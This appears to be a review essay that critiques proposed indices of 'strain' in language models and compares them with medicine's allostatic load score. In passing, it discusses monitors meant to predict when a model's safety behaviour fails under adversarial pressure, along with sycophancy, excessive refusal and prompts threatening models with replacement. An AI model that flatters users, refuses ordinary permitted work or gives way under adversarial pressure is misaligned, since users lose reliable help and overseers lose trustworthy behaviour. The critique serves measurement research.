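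Gupta and colleagues, citing Cronbach and Meehl, state that a valid score should rise when the presentation gets worse and stay roughly the same when only the problem gets harder. They report that their score changed much less in tests of difficulty than in tests of presentation. This is evidence of discriminant validity, which the Fatigue Index lacks. They also compared the score with simpler measures on problems that the network had not seen in training. The table gives the AUROC for telling the harder presentation from the easier one, averaged over the five models.

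| Change to the prompt | Prompt length | Entropy | Plain probe | Extraneous Load Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More unrelated problems | 1.000 | 0.492 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| More similar problems | 0.488 | 0.526 | 0.777 | 0.924 |
| A second task | 0.787 | 0.623 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Shuffled statements | 0.500 | 0.606 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| An element left to infer | 0.487 | 0.545 | 0.641 | 0.705 |

Entropy, averaged over the generated tokens, never performs far above chance. This counts against indices that rely on it, at least for this kind of load. The plain probe, which reads only the activations at the last token of the question, does as well as the composite on three of the five changes. The composite has clear incremental validity for similar problems and a little for missing elements.

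The labels, however, record only which version of the prompt the model received, so they don't measure how much that version reduced accuracy. Adding a second task had effects ranging from a gain of 0.2 percentage points to a loss of 6.5, and the score detected it almost perfectly. Leaving an element for the model to infer lowered accuracy by 36.9 points in one family of tasks, yet the score was weakest at detecting this change. These results are compatible because the AUROC depends on how consistent a difference is as well as on its size. But the score may detect a second task almost perfectly only because the activations encode that the prompt contains one.

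Gupta and colleagues also steered models towards lower-load activations while the models answered questions about long documents. The average gain on two datasets was 0.42 points of F1, a measure of overlap with the reference answer. This suggests a weak connection between the load score and performance.

Any change in a text moves a model's activations somewhat, so a score of internal disturbance has to allow for that. Zhao, Han and Hovy (2026) do so in *When Correct Decisions Hide Internal Stress*, a study of models that process both images and text. A model had to choose which of two captions fitted an image. One caption was right, and the other was either wrong in some specific respect, such as an object or a relation, or a harmless rewording. The researchers measured how far each alternative moved the activations just before the answer, using the cosine distance between the two sets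 of activations. They kept only the cases in which the model rejected the wrong caption whichever caption came first.

Wrong captions moved the activations further than rewordings did in all three model families, but further than a caption taken from another image in only some models. The drift term in Marwah and colleagues' index has no such control for ordinary rewording. A model that detects a conflict between caption and image must represent it somehow, so the extra movement could be a sign of correct processing. Zhao and colleagues interpret it as sensitivity to "stress" in the caption, not as evidence of later failure. They report several diagnostics as a profile instead of combining them into one number.

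### An index modelled on brain recordings

In *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, Ugail and Howard (2026) analyse activations the way neuroscientists analyse an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. They had GPT-2-medium, a model with 345 million parameters and 24 layers, generate 256 tokens per trial. At each token, they recorded 32 of the 1,024 activations in each of layers 1, 4, 7 and 10, which gave 128 series of 256 values.

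One component of their index is long-range correlation, measured by the Hurst exponent, $H$. To estimate it, they take the running total of a series, cut it into windows of 4 to 32 tokens, and fit a straight line in each window. The exponent describes how fast the deviations from these lines grow as the windows get longer. A value of 0.5 means that the series has no memory, and a higher value means that high readings tend to follow high readings. Ugail and Howard then convert the exponent into a measure of closeness to a target:

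$$H_{\text{eff}} = \exp\left[-\frac{(H-0.7)^2}{2 \times 0.15^2}\right]$$

The target of 0.7 is typical of EEGs from awake people. An EEG takes 250 to 1,000 samples per second, while a language model provides one per token, and there is no obvious reason for the best value to be the same for both. Ugail and Howard call the target a heuristic, since nobody has worked one out for language models.

The other component, metastability, measures how much the synchrony between the series varies. They filter each series to keep cycles of about 7 to 20 tokens, then compute how closely the 128 series are in step at each token, from 0 for scattered to 1 for aligned. Metastability, $M$, is the standard deviation of this figure over the text. It is high when the series keep falling in and out of step. The index gives the two components equal weight:

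$$\Psi' = 0.5\,H_z + 0.5\,M_z$$

The subscript $z$ marks a component standardised over all 75 trials in the experiment. The index therefore always averages zero across those trials, and each trial's score depends on the others. The engineer's database migration would have no score until someone chose a set of runs to compare it with.

Ugail and Howard ran 15 trials in each of five conditions. The mean index was 0.411 for prompts that asked for reasoning and −0.575 for prompts that asked the model to repeat a word or phrase. With the reasoning prompts and a very high temperature of 2.5, it was −0.194. In the other two conditions, they damaged blocks 20 to 23 of the model. Removing 12 of the 16 attention heads in each of these blocks gave a mean of 0.167, and adding noise to the blocks' weights gave 0.191.

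After correction for multiple comparisons, the reasoning condition differed significantly only from the high-temperature condition. The comparison with repetition is also unclear because the means and standard errors in the results table imply a t-statistic of about 7.9, but the text gives 2.48.

The location of the damage is a bigger problem. A model runs its blocks in order, so damage in blocks 20 to 23 can affect the activations in blocks 1 to 10 only through the text. The damaged blocks change the probabilities of the next token, so the program picks different tokens, which enter the bottom of the model at the next step. If the intact model processed the damaged model's text, blocks 1 to 10 would produce the same activations and the index would be the same. So the index, as Ugail and Howard measured it, cannot distinguish a damaged model from an intact one processing the same text.

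This applies to all five conditions, because blocks 1 to 10 had the same weights throughout. A higher temperature, for example, only changes how the program picks tokens. Every difference in the index therefore comes from a difference between texts, and a simple measure of vocabulary or repetition might have separated the conditions equally well. The experiment could not have found anything in the activations that the text does not reveal, which is the reason to read them.

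Ugail and Howard acknowledge that the damage reached their recordings indirectly, and they recommend recording the damaged blocks as well. With blocks 1 and 4 alone, the model with missing heads scored higher than the intact one, 0.444 against 0.196. They suggest that the higher score may come from the altered text, and they do not take it as an improvement. They also note that the conditions differ in output entropy and vocabulary as well as in reasoning, and that nobody has established how the index relates to task performance.

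*Training Deep Visual Networks Beyond Loss and Accuracy* (2026) later used the formula's two components, with adjustable weights, for image-processing networks. There, synchrony varies over rounds of training, not over tokens, so a high value describes the history of a network's training rather than its state during a task. Similar formulas alone do not justify applying results from one setting to the other.

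### Clinical names for what probes detect

StressProbe is a proposed monitor for Llama 3.1 8B. Its project page, *When Models Break Under Pressure*, claims that internal analogues of anxiety, avoidance, helplessness and rumination rise before a model's safety behaviour fails. All four analogues could be given plainer names.

The measure of anxiety is uncertainty under conflicting signals on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A model might be uncertain there because it has learned both the misconception and the correction. Avoidance is activity in the model's refusal circuit on harmless prompts from XSTest, which tests for excessive refusal. Helplessness is a loss of confidence in facts when a user pushes back, measured on Anthropic's tests for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Rumination is the autocorrelation of attention patterns,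 or how closely the pattern at one position resembles the pattern at others. It has no dataset of its own, and a long table or list of similar items could also raise it.

Uncertainty, excessive refusal, sycophancy and repetitive attention are all worth monitoring, but giving them clinical names implies that they are forms of one kind of pathology. To support this, the designers would have to show at least that the four measures rise together, and for reasons other than a shared response to difficult prompts.

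The designers exposed the model to five levels of pressure (benign, leading, disagreement, emotional and adversarial). Their main claim is that the internal measures spike one level before the behaviour fails. But a level is a type of prompt, not a unit of time. If the measures rise at emotional prompts and failures begin at adversarial ones, a classifier that read only the user's messages could give the same warning. To show that the activations add information, the designers would need evidence that the monitor can distinguish conversations that later fail from those that do not, at the same level of pressure.

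Other probe results suggest that this comparison matters. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* found that features from a Llama model identified the subject area of a prompt with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for the model's future behaviour reached 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome. In five of six cases, probes trained on one subject area gave no benefit in another. A monitor that appears to detect an approaching failure may mostly detect the kind of conversation in which failures are common.

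StressProbe also used activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another to see whether the output changes. It claims that this confirms that the internal states cause the failures. But StressProbe defines avoidance as activity in the refusal circuit, so changing that activity should change refusals whether or not the model has anything like avoidance. The project page gives no accuracy figures, sample sizes or false-alarm rates, and no full paper or code appears to be public, so StressProbe is best treated as a hypothesis for now.

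A simpler valence metric, tested on three open models, does have published results. It translates activations in selected layers into the words they most favour, then subtracts the frequency of distress words from the frequency of flourishing words. The prompts opened with a sentence that threatened the model with replacement, reassured it, or did neither. The metric identified the type of opening in 64 to 76 per cent of cases. The models' own one-word reports of how the message "sat" with them matched the type of opening in 30 to 50 per cent of cases, and guessing would give about 33 per cent.

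This comparison favours the metric because it treats the type of sentence in the prompt as the correct answer. A model that reported "neutral" after a threat counted as wrong, though nobody knows what state it was in. The metric did respond about 15 times as strongly to threats against the model as to a user's bad mood, so it does more than register negative language. The causal test is weaker evidence, because the researchers pushed the word scores in a direction derived from those same scores. They found that the metric moved, but this largely follows from how they calculate it.

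### A close fit to a disputed judgement

"Collapse" may seem easier to define for a model than anxiety or distress, because people can read a response and judge whether it has fallen apart. In *The Curve Was Stable. The Judgment Was Not*, Kim (2026) describes a study of how models respond to conflicts between values, such as whether to break a confidence to prevent harm. Kim says a response collapses when it stops sustaining a coherent account of the conflict, for example by swinging between incompatible positions or retreating into general reassurance.

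The study used 60 scenarios at five levels of conflict and more than 9,000 responses from three model families, with varied temperatures, sampling methods and personas. Kim related the rate of collapse to two signals, the effective variance of the sampling and the entropy per token. The curve resembles Kramers' formula from physics, which describes how often a particle shaken by random noise escapes from a well:

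$$r \propto e^{-\Delta/D}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the barrier height and $D$ is the noise strength. The escape rate rises as the noise increases. The curve accounted for over nine-tenths of the variation in the fitted values (adjusted R² of 0.93 to 0.94). Its slopes in the three model families were similar enough to meet an equivalence standard set in advance.

Kim presents the formula as a description, not a physics of language models. Variance and entropy express the same relationship in two ways, so they do not confirm each other. Raising the temperature increases entropy and also makes text less coherent, so entropy and collapse would be linked to some extent even if conflict between values had no effect. The curve may also closely fit rates of collapse without predicting which individual responses will collapse.

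The human judgements were far less consistent than the curve. Three trained raters judged whether 1,500 responses had collapsed, and any two of them agreed about 57 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only about 0.04 to 0.05. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 55 per cent agreement.

Judgements this unreliable can still give a smooth curve, because averaging over many responses removes much of the random disagreement and lets a weak common tendency show up in the rates. But Kim's estimate of collapse also combines the human judgements with a calibration based on entropy and variance. If entropy contributes to the estimate, part of the relationship between collapse and entropy is a result of how collapse was calculated.

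Kim reports the low agreement without treating it as mere noise or as proof that people hold different values, and writes, "A clean model fit does not make a contested construct clean." Kim also lists results that would count against the relationship, such as different slopes in other model families, or a pattern that disappears once the analysis allows for differences between the 60 scenarios. This is closer to what Cronbach and Meehl asked for than most work on strain indices, but researchers cannot use "collapse" as an outcome for a strain index until raters can agree on it.

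### Two formulas in need of an outside test

Both of the remaining scores have precise definitions, but no independent evidence supports them. Abreu Filho (2026), in *The Invariant Energetic Cost of Constraint Persistence*, proposes a measure called harm-conditioned computational friction. It is a proposal without data. The idea is that a robustly aligned model does extra internal work when a prompt turns harmful. To measure this work, researchers would find a direction in the activations associated with safety, remove it, and compare the model with and without it:

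$$\Delta\Phi(x) = f(M, x) - f(M_{\neg\text{safety}}, x)$$

Here $f$ is some measure of processing load for prompt $x$, such as time per token or the size of the activations. In this scheme, high friction with low entropy is a good sign because it suggests a firm refusal, while high friction with high entropy suggests conflict. The same friction score could therefore be reassuring or worrying depending on the entropy, and a weighted sum of the two would hide this.

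Abreu Filho suggests a sensible test using pairs of harmful and harmless prompts matched for length, style and technical vocabulary. The harmful prompt should produce more friction, with the peak where the harmful request begins. But the result could depend on how friction is measured. Abreu Filho notes that standard models do a constant number of calculations per token. If researchers instead measure the size of the activations, removing a direction never increases that size at that layer, and reduces it most where the activations point strongly along that direction. Researchers would choose the direction because it separates harmful from harmless prompts, so harmful prompts would tend to show more friction by construction.

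Karimov and Alekberli (2026), in *An Information-Geometric Framework for Stability Analysis of Large Language Models*, do have data, but their main comparison could have come out only one way. They start with a simple stability score, $E = U - S$, where $U$ is task performance and $S$ is the disorder of the scenario. (They call $S$ entropy, but it is a rating from a benchmark and not next-token entropy.) Their improved score is

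$$E^* = U - \frac{S}{1+B}, \qquad B = 0.5\,I + 0.5\,C$$

where $I$ rates the consistency of the output and $C$ rates behaviour such as safe refusal. They describe both as proxies for internal structure, but take them from outputs and benchmark records, not from activations.

The improved score, $E^*$, was higher than $E$ in all 80 combinations of four models and twenty scenarios, by 0.0299 on average, with a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸. But $E^*$ must exceed $E$ whenever $S$ and $B$ are positive, because the difference between them is $S \times B/(1+B)$. With the average values of 0.0639 for $S$ and 0.89 for $B$, this formula gives about 0.030, almost exactly the reported difference. The significant result therefore follows from how the scores are defined and is not evidence about the models.

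Karimov and Alekberli acknowledge that the gain is partly structural and that their data contain no independently labelled failures. Even with such labels, it would be circular to say that a score predicts task performance if it includes performance on the same task.

### The scores side by side

| Score | Signals | Weights | Compared with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraneous Load Score | 30 features of activations on the prompt | Learned for each model | Easier and harder versions of a prompt | Labels ignore how much the change hurt |
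| Caption displacement | Movement of activations before an answer | None; a profile of diagnostics | Reworded and unrelated captions | No link to later failure |
| GPT-2 dynamical index | Long-range correlation and varying synchrony | Half each | Five conditions, 15 trials each | Every difference comes through the text |
| Valence metric | Distress and flourishing words favoured by activations | Simple difference | Type of opening sentence | May reflect only what the prompt is about |
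| Interpretative collapse | Sampling variance and entropy | Fitted curve | Human judgements of collapse | Raters barely agreed beyond chance |
| StressProbe | Three probes and attention autocorrelation | Not stated | Failures at five levels of pressure | No published figures |
| Entropic-stress stability | Performance, disorder and two output ratings | Fixed in advance | A simpler version of the same score | Improvement follows from the formula |
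| Computational friction (proposal) | Cost of safety processing, and entropy | No single formula | Nothing yet | No data |

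## What happened when medicine put accumulated stress into one number?

The strain indices described so far are new, but medicine has about thirty years of experience with a similar score. It is meant to measure allostatic load, the wear on the body that researchers attribute to repeated adaptation to stress. Nobody can observe this wear directly, so researchers usually combine several biomarkers, such as blood pressure and cholesterol, into one number. The score predicts death, but research groups have never agreed on which biomarkers to include, and the stress hormones central to the theory have added little to its predictions.

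### From a theory of stress to a count of ten

McEwen and Stellar (1993), in *Stress and the individual*, proposed allostatic load to explain how chronic stress leads to disease. They argued that the body's systems fluctuate to meet demands, a process known as allostasis, whereas the older idea of homeostasis held that the body keeps its internal conditions constant. They defined allostatic load as the long-term harm from these responses when challenges keep recurring or never let up. McEwen (1998) later described allostasis as critical to survival, though it can lead to allostatic load. A high reading at one moment may therefore be a healthy response, and only the accumulated harm counts as load.

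In this theory, the damage begins with stress hormones. When someone recognises a threat, the sympathetic nervous system releases epinephrine (adrenaline) and norepinephrine (noradrenaline), which quickly raise heart rate, blood pressure and breathing rate. A slower system releases cortisol, which keeps the muscles supplied with energy. These hormones help the body through a short challenge, but if they stay active for too long, they can disturb the cardiovascular, metabolic and immune systems, which can lead to illness and early death. *Glucocorticoid-Mediated Developmental Programming of Vertebrate Stress Responsivity* gives the example of a change in cortisol that causes high blood sugar and then diabetes.

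Seeman and colleagues published the first index in *Price of adaptation* (1997), four years after the theory. They used data from the MacArthur study of successful ageing, which followed a group of older Americans. Each participant got one point for each of ten measurements that fell in the riskiest quarter of the group. The table shows this scoring for an invented patient, and its explanations of what the measurements indicate draw partly on *The Biology of Inequalities in Health*.

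| Measurement | What it indicates | Patient's place in the group | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epinephrine | Stress response | Second-lowest quarter | 0 |
| Norepinephrine | Stress response | Highest quarter | 1 |
| Cortisol | Stress response | Second-highest quarter | 0 |
| DHEA-S, an adrenal hormone (low is risky) | Adrenal function | Lowest quarter | 1 |
| Systolic blood pressure | Cardiovascular activity | Highest quarter | 1 |
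| Diastolic blood pressure | Cardiovascular activity | Second-highest quarter | 0 |
| Waist-to-hip ratio | Long-term metabolism and fat storage | Highest quarter | 1 |
| HDL cholesterol (low is risky) | Long-term risk to the arteries | Second-lowest quarter | 0 |
| Total cholesterol | Long-term risk to the arteries | Second-highest quarter | 0 |
| Glycated haemoglobin | Average blood sugar over two to three months | Second-highest quarter | 0 |

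The patient scores 4 out of 10. Every measurement counts equally, so someone with four points from hormones gets the same score as someone with four from blood pressure, cholesterol and blood sugar. The score also depends on the comparison group, so the same patient might score 6 among healthier people and 2 among sicker ones. Because a quarter of the group gets each point, the group's average is always about 2.5, however stressed its members are. Some later researchers avoid this problem by using fixed clinical thresholds, but Ugail and Howard's index for GPT-2 has the same limitation as the original score.

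The early results were promising. Higher scores went with poorer physical and cognitive functioning, and they predicted further decline and a higher risk of cardiovascular disease. In *Allostatic load as a marker of cumulative biological risk*, Seeman and colleagues (2001) then reported seven-year outcomes for 1,189 participants aged 70 to 79. Those with higher scores at the start were more likely to have died or declined, though the link with new cardiovascular disease was marginal.

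### One name for many indices

Seeman and colleagues picked their ten measurements from data that the MacArthur study had already collected. They did not intend the set as a standard, and Seeman later wrote that it "was not meant to be comprehensive". Other researchers also used whatever their own data contained. McCrory, McLoughlin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a consensus definition of allostatic load*, call the result "atheoretical drift". They cite one review that counted 51 biomarkers across 58 studies, and another that counted 59 across 26 studies, with between 6 and 25 in a single index. Even with the same data, from the large US health survey NHANES, researchers calculated allostatic load in 18 different ways across 21 analyses.

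Many later indices left out the stress hormones. One reason, according to *Comprehensive allostatic load risk index*, is that cardiovascular, metabolic and inflammatory markers are easier to collect in large studies. In the review of 26 studies, every index included cardiovascular and metabolic markers, but only 58 per cent included hormones. Some groups measured many more markers. *The mediating effect of allostatic load* used 27 biomarkers from a US study in which participants spent a day at a research centre. It counted both unusually high and unusually low cortisol as risks, so a person with very low cortisol would get a point there but none in an index that counts only high cortisol.

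A finding about one of these indices may not hold for another, even though both are called allostatic load. Researchers mostly agree that allostatic load means wear from repeated stress, unlike Cronbach and Meehl's two researchers, who had different ideas of aggressiveness. But this definition does not determine what to measure. Strain indices can have the same problem, as the Fatigue Index's two conflicting entropy bands for one model show.

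### How well the score predicts death

Despite this variety, high scores are fairly consistently associated with higher death rates. *Allostatic Load and Mortality* (Parker et al., 2022) reviewed 17 studies, and in all of them people with high allostatic load died at a higher rate. Pooling ten of the studies gave a hazard ratio of 1.22, meaning the death rate was 22 per cent higher with high load than with low load. For death from cardiovascular disease, the ratio was 1.31 across six studies. However, the ratios in individual studies ranged from 1.08 to 2.75 for death from any cause. In most of the pooled estimates, over 90 per cent of the variation came from differences between the studies rather than chance. An average over such different studies is hard to apply to any particular index.

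One of the strongest results comes from a cohort of people born in Britain in a single week of 1958. In *Allostatic load and subsequent all-cause mortality*, Castagné, Garès and colleagues (2018) scored 8,113 of them on 14 biomarkers at about age 45. Over a median of ten and a half years, 132 died. People who scored 5 or more died at 3.56 times the rate of people who scored 0 to 2. Age cannot explain the difference, since everyone was the same age. Adjusting for childhood circumstances, education, smoking, drinking, exercise, weight, occupation and housing reduced the ratio to 2.57 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.59 to 4.15).

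Even so, the score does little to predict whether any one person will die during the study. About 3.0 per cent of the high scorers died, compared with 0.9 per cent of the low scorers.

The published counts also allow a comparison with single biomarkers. Of the 1,876 people with a high score, 56 died. Of the 1,896 with a high level of C-reactive protein (CRP), a marker of inflammation, 56 died. Of the 1,957 with low peak expiratory flow, a measure of how fast someone can breathe out, 57 died. At these thresholds, a doctor would have identified as many of the deaths with either test alone as with all 14 biomarkers.

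Castagné and colleagues conclude that the full score predicted death better than any single biomarker. Its hazard ratio is higher, but that ratio compares high scorers with low scorers and excludes everyone in between, whereas the ratios for single biomarkers compare the riskiest quarter with everyone else. The full score does seem to have some incremental validity, since its hazard ratio was still 2.27 after adjustment for CRP.

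Age matters much more in a study of adults of all ages. *Allostatic load as a predictor of all-cause and cause-specific mortality* (Robertson, Beveridge and Bromley, 2017) used an index of eight biomarkers, none of them a stress hormone, for 4,488 people aged 16 and over in the 2003 Scottish Health Survey. Before adjustment, each extra point was associated with a death rate about 45 per cent higher. After adjustment for age, sex and deprivation, the increase over five years was only 7 per cent per point, and the confidence interval (0.94 to 1.22) included 1, which means no effect. Age accounted for nearly all of the drop, because older people tend to have higher scores and are more likely to die whatever their score.

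Over ten years, the adjusted increase was 8 per cent per point, with a confidence interval from 1 to 16 per cent. This result is statistically significant and the five-year result is not, but the two estimates are almost the same. The difference in significance is probably because the longer period included 618 deaths instead of 258, not because allostatic load takes ten years to have an effect. Text length could confound a strain index for language models as age confounds this one.

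Robertson and colleagues found no link between the score and any specific cause of death, which they think weakens the case for using it as a predictive tool. This result is hard to reconcile with the score's unadjusted hazard ratio of 1.46 for death overall. The unadjusted ratios for the separate causes lie between 0.91 and 1.04. A person's total risk of death is the sum of the risks from each cause, so a score unrelated to every cause could not be linked to death overall. The two analyses must differ somehow, perhaps because the analysis by cause included only people who had died.

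In the Scottish index, higher diastolic blood pressure and higher total cholesterol also went with a lower risk of death after adjustment for age, the opposite of what the index assumes. Attention to the prompt had the same problem in the Fatigue Index. HDL cholesterol, glycated haemoglobin and waist-to-hip ratio each predicted death about as well as the whole index or better, although Robertson and colleagues caution that the measurements are on different scales.

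### The search for a standard set

McCrory and colleagues wanted to replace the many definitions with one. They assembled data on 67,126 people aged 40 to 111 from 13 cohorts in Europe, the United States, South Africa and Taiwan. The data covered 40 biomarkers from 12 physiological systems, including the liver, the kidneys and the two main stress-hormone systems. For each biomarker, they compared people in the riskiest quarter with everyone else on grip strength, walking speed and self-rated health. They adjusted for age and sex, and for height in most of the physical comparisons. Then they pooled the results across cohorts and looked for the best biomarker in each system.

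Nine of the 12 systems had a biomarker judged reliable. People in the riskiest quarter for CRP, for example, had a grip 0.78 kilograms weaker and walked 6.35 centimetres per second more slowly. Their odds of rating their health as fair or poor were 1.88 times as high. The evidence for some of the nine was weaker. Low HDL cholesterol went with slower walking and worse self-rated health, but the difference in grip strength was only 0.09 kilograms, and its confidence interval included zero.

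Five of the nine biomarkers were available in almost every cohort: CRP, resting heart rate, HDL cholesterol, waist-to-height ratio and glycated haemoglobin. McCrory and colleagues combined them into a score from 0 to 5 and tested whether it predicted death in the ten cohorts with suitable records, which covered 2 to 14 years. They also rebuilt indices from earlier publications and compared them with the five-biomarker score in the same people.

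The five biomarkers generally predicted death at least as well as the longer lists. The odds ratio was 1.31, or 1.34 with clinical thresholds instead of each cohort's own quartiles. Adding peak expiratory flow improved the predictions markedly, while DHEA-S and a marker of kidney function helped less. McCrory and colleagues did not use deaths to choose the biomarkers, which strengthens the test, but it is not fully independent because many of the same people supplied the data for both choosing the biomarkers and testing them.

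The main stress hormones cortisol, epinephrine and norepinephrine were not related to grip strength, walking speed or self-rated health. DHEA-S was an exception, since low levels went with worse results on all three. But DHEA-S also declines steeply with age, and McCrory and colleagues describe it as a reliable marker of ageing, so this result does not clearly support the theory of stress. In the 1958 cohort, the cortisol part of the score did not predict death either (fully adjusted hazard ratio 0.85, confidence interval 0.58 to 1.23).

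### Fidelity to the theory or better predictions

McCrory and colleagues acknowledge that these results leave researchers with a dilemma. Researchers can keep the stress hormones because they are central to the theory, or they can choose whichever biomarkers best predict poor health. McCrory and colleagues chose biomarkers for prediction, "irrespective of their association with stress". Their index covers inflammation, heart rate, body fat, cholesterol and blood sugar, and it would predict death just as well if it were called a cardiometabolic risk score. Calling it a measure of wear from stress requires a different kind of evidence, which this analysis could not provide because it did not include how much stress people had experienced.

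Critics say allostatic load lacks construct validity because its formula varies from study to study. McCrory and colleagues suggest that a standard set of biomarkers may help answer this criticism. A standard set would make studies easier to compare, but researchers could agree on a formula and still be wrong about what it measures.

An index without the hormones may suffer from what Messick called construct underrepresentation, because it omits the first step of the theory. But including hormones that predict nothing makes a simple count less informative about future health, because a point for one of them counts as much as a point for a biomarker that predicts well.

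McCrory and colleagues reply that the hormones have not been tested fairly. Only three of their 13 cohorts had measured cortisol in urine, and only two had measured epinephrine and norepinephrine. These hormones are difficult to measure well. Their levels also change quickly during the day, so an overnight average might miss the harmful patterns. This defence is reasonable, and some evidence supports it. *Glucocorticoid-Mediated Developmental Programming* reports that cortisol did contribute to the index's predictions in the original MacArthur data.

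A shortage of data is a less likely explanation for the result in the 1958 cohort, because Castagné and colleagues had salivary cortisol readings for a large group. But only 17.6 per cent of participants got a point for the first cortisol reading, when a quarter should have. Castagné and colleagues probably counted missing readings as low risk, which would have hidden part of any real effect.

Even if the theory is correct, there is another reason to expect weak results from the hormones: measurements near the start of a causal chain tend to predict the outcome less well than those near the end. Suppose that cortisol correlates 0.3 with blood sugar, that blood sugar correlates 0.3 with later illness, and that cortisol affects illness in no other way. The correlation between cortisol and illness is then 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09, which a small study would probably miss. The weak results for cortisol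 therefore do not refute the theory. A strong link between blood sugar and death does not support it either, because high blood sugar would predict death whatever had caused it.

Higher scores in people who have been through more stress would be more direct evidence. Castagné and colleagues cite their earlier work on the 1958 cohort, which found that people with adverse childhood experiences, such as neglect or time in care, did have higher scores in middle age. However, the link ran largely through education, wealth, body mass and health behaviours in adulthood. The finding is compatible with the theory, but it also has a simpler explanation, which is that someone who smokes or gains weight after a difficult childhood may develop inflammation without much involvement of stress hormones.

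### The effect of medication

Blood pressure and total cholesterol were both in the original index, yet they did badly in the analysis by McCrory and colleagues. People in the riskiest quarter for blood pressure even had a slightly stronger grip. Medication explains part of this, because many older people take drugs for high blood pressure or cholesterol and can have normal readings despite a long history of either. In the nine cohorts with medication records, counting people on blood pressure drugs as high risk made the link between blood pressure and poor health substantially stronger.

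Researchers disagree about how to score people who take such drugs. Some give them the point, some use the measured level, and some give them half a point. Suppose the patient in the table starts taking blood pressure tablets, and her systolic pressure falls below the highest quarter. If the rules apply only to systolic pressure, her new score is 4, 3 or 3.5, respectively.

Whether she should keep the point depends on what the index is supposed to measure. She should keep it if the index measures wear that has already happened, because the tablets do not undo that wear. If the index measures her present condition, the lower pressure is a real improvement and she should lose the point. A prescription also shows that a doctor has already found something wrong, so keeping the point may improve predictions for a reason that has little to do with stress.

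Correcting for medication does not always change the results much. Robertson and colleagues added 10 mmHg to the systolic pressure of people on blood pressure drugs and made similar corrections for other drugs, but their results were much the same without any correction.

Something similar can happen when software controls one of the signals in a strain index, as Chatsparent does with entropy. A normal reading then gives little information about what the model would do without the control.

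### Scores from proteins and DNA

Researchers have recently tried to replace the clinical measurements with molecular ones. This could reduce the disagreement over definitions, because different laboratories could apply the same formula to blood samples.

In *A Circulating Proteomic Signature of Allostatic Load Is Associated with Multisystem Disease*, Guan, Shen and colleagues (2026) developed a score called ProAL50 from the blood proteins of participants in the UK Biobank, a large health study. They first calculated an ordinary allostatic load score from 11 biomarkers, none of them a stress hormone, and medication use. They then trained a statistical model to predict this score from 2,919 proteins and kept the 50 with the largest weights. ProAL50's correlation with the ordinary score was 0.72 in participants not used for training and 0.62 in a separate US cohort.

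The protein score, ProAL50, predicted death only slightly better than the ordinary score. Guan and colleagues had data on 37,089 people, of whom 3,637 died over about 12 years. The hazard ratio per standard deviation increase was 1.22 for ProAL50 and 1.17 for the ordinary score. The C-index, which measures how well a score ranks people by risk, much as the AUROC does, differed by 0.002.

The gain was larger for new cases of type 2 diabetes, at 0.019. But the ordinary score includes glycated haemoglobin, which doctors use to detect diabetes, so the model may partly be detecting the early stages of the disease. Guan and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but they found a similar gain when they left out the first two years of follow-up, which makes undiagnosed cases less likely to explain the whole result.

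An earlier version of the paper, *A Circulating Proteomic Signature of Allostatic Load Predicts Multisystem Disease and Mortality* (April 2026), described ProAL50 as replacing and surpassing traditional allostatic load. The version published in September describes the two measures as complementary. The earlier version also reported that the 50 proteins clustered in pathways for fat metabolism and inflammation, but none of these pathways remained significant when Guan and colleagues compared the 50 with the other proteins their test could detect.

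In the UK Biobank, brisk walkers scored about half a standard deviation lower than slow walkers on both scores. People with anxiety scored only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations higher than people without it, and people who drank heavily scored lower than people who never drank. This pattern might appear if the scores measure wear from stress, but it might also appear if they measure general physical health.

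Chamberlain, Ackermann and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an epigenetic signature of allostatic load*, built a score from DNA methylation, the chemical tags on DNA that affect how cells use their genes. They used methylation at 32 places on the DNA, measured in a Swiss cohort whose clinical data included cortisol. The score accounted for 59 per cent of the variation in clinical allostatic load in that cohort, but this figure includes the people they trained it on.

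They then tested a version with 23 places on a cohort of Scots aged about 70, where it accounted for only 16 per cent. Some of the drop may be because the Scottish cohort's clinical score used a different formula and included no hormones.

At the start of follow-up, the methylation score predicted death in the Scottish cohort better than the clinical score did, with a hazard ratio of 1.68 per standard deviation compared with 1.33. The methylation score's ratio then declined. Because the two scores shared so little variation, much of the methylation score's predictive power probably comes from something the clinical score does not measure. Chamberlain and colleagues say the methylation changes may be an effect of allostatic load rather than a direct reflection of it.

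The molecular scores do not resolve the dilemma between fidelity and prediction. A model trained to reproduce an index captures whatever the index measures. Guan and colleagues accept that ProAL50 inherits the limitations of allostatic load. Their index contained no stress hormones, so even perfect agreement with it would not show that ProAL50 reflects the first step of the theory. The agreement is also weak evidence of convergent validity, because they trained the model to produce it. Similarly, a probe trained to reproduce the Fatigue Index from a model's activations might be quicker to compute and might predict failures better, but its agreement with the index would not show that either one measures fatigue.

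A standard molecular score could still be useful in experiments that test whether reducing people's stress lowers their allostatic load. Chamberlain and colleagues cite a review in which scores changed significantly in four of six intervention studies. Those studies were small and used different biomarkers and scoring methods, so it is hard to tell whether the interventions changed the same thing.

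## Does a language model have anything in which strain could build up?

Allostatic load is wear that a body carries from one stressful event to the next. A language model has no body, so an index based on allostatic load needs something else in which strain could accumulate. Whether a model has such a thing depends on what "strain" means.

### Four meanings of strain

"Strain" could mean the demand of the task, the computation the model spends on it, a temporary state that affects later behaviour, or lasting wear. Each meaning leads to different predictions about the engineer's database migration.

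| Meaning | Example | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | The model has to follow 40 instructions at once instead of 5 | Strain rises when the instructions arrive and falls when the engineer withdraws them, whatever came before |
| Computation | The model writes pages of reasoning before each command | Strain follows the number of tokens, whether or not the work is correct |
| Temporary state | The model makes mistakes in an easy file after an hour of failed tests | Given the same new request, a run with a harder past does worse, and the difference fades or ends with a restart |
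| Lasting wear | Tuesday's run goes badly because Monday's was hard | A fresh conversation starts worse than it would have before, and a restart does not help |

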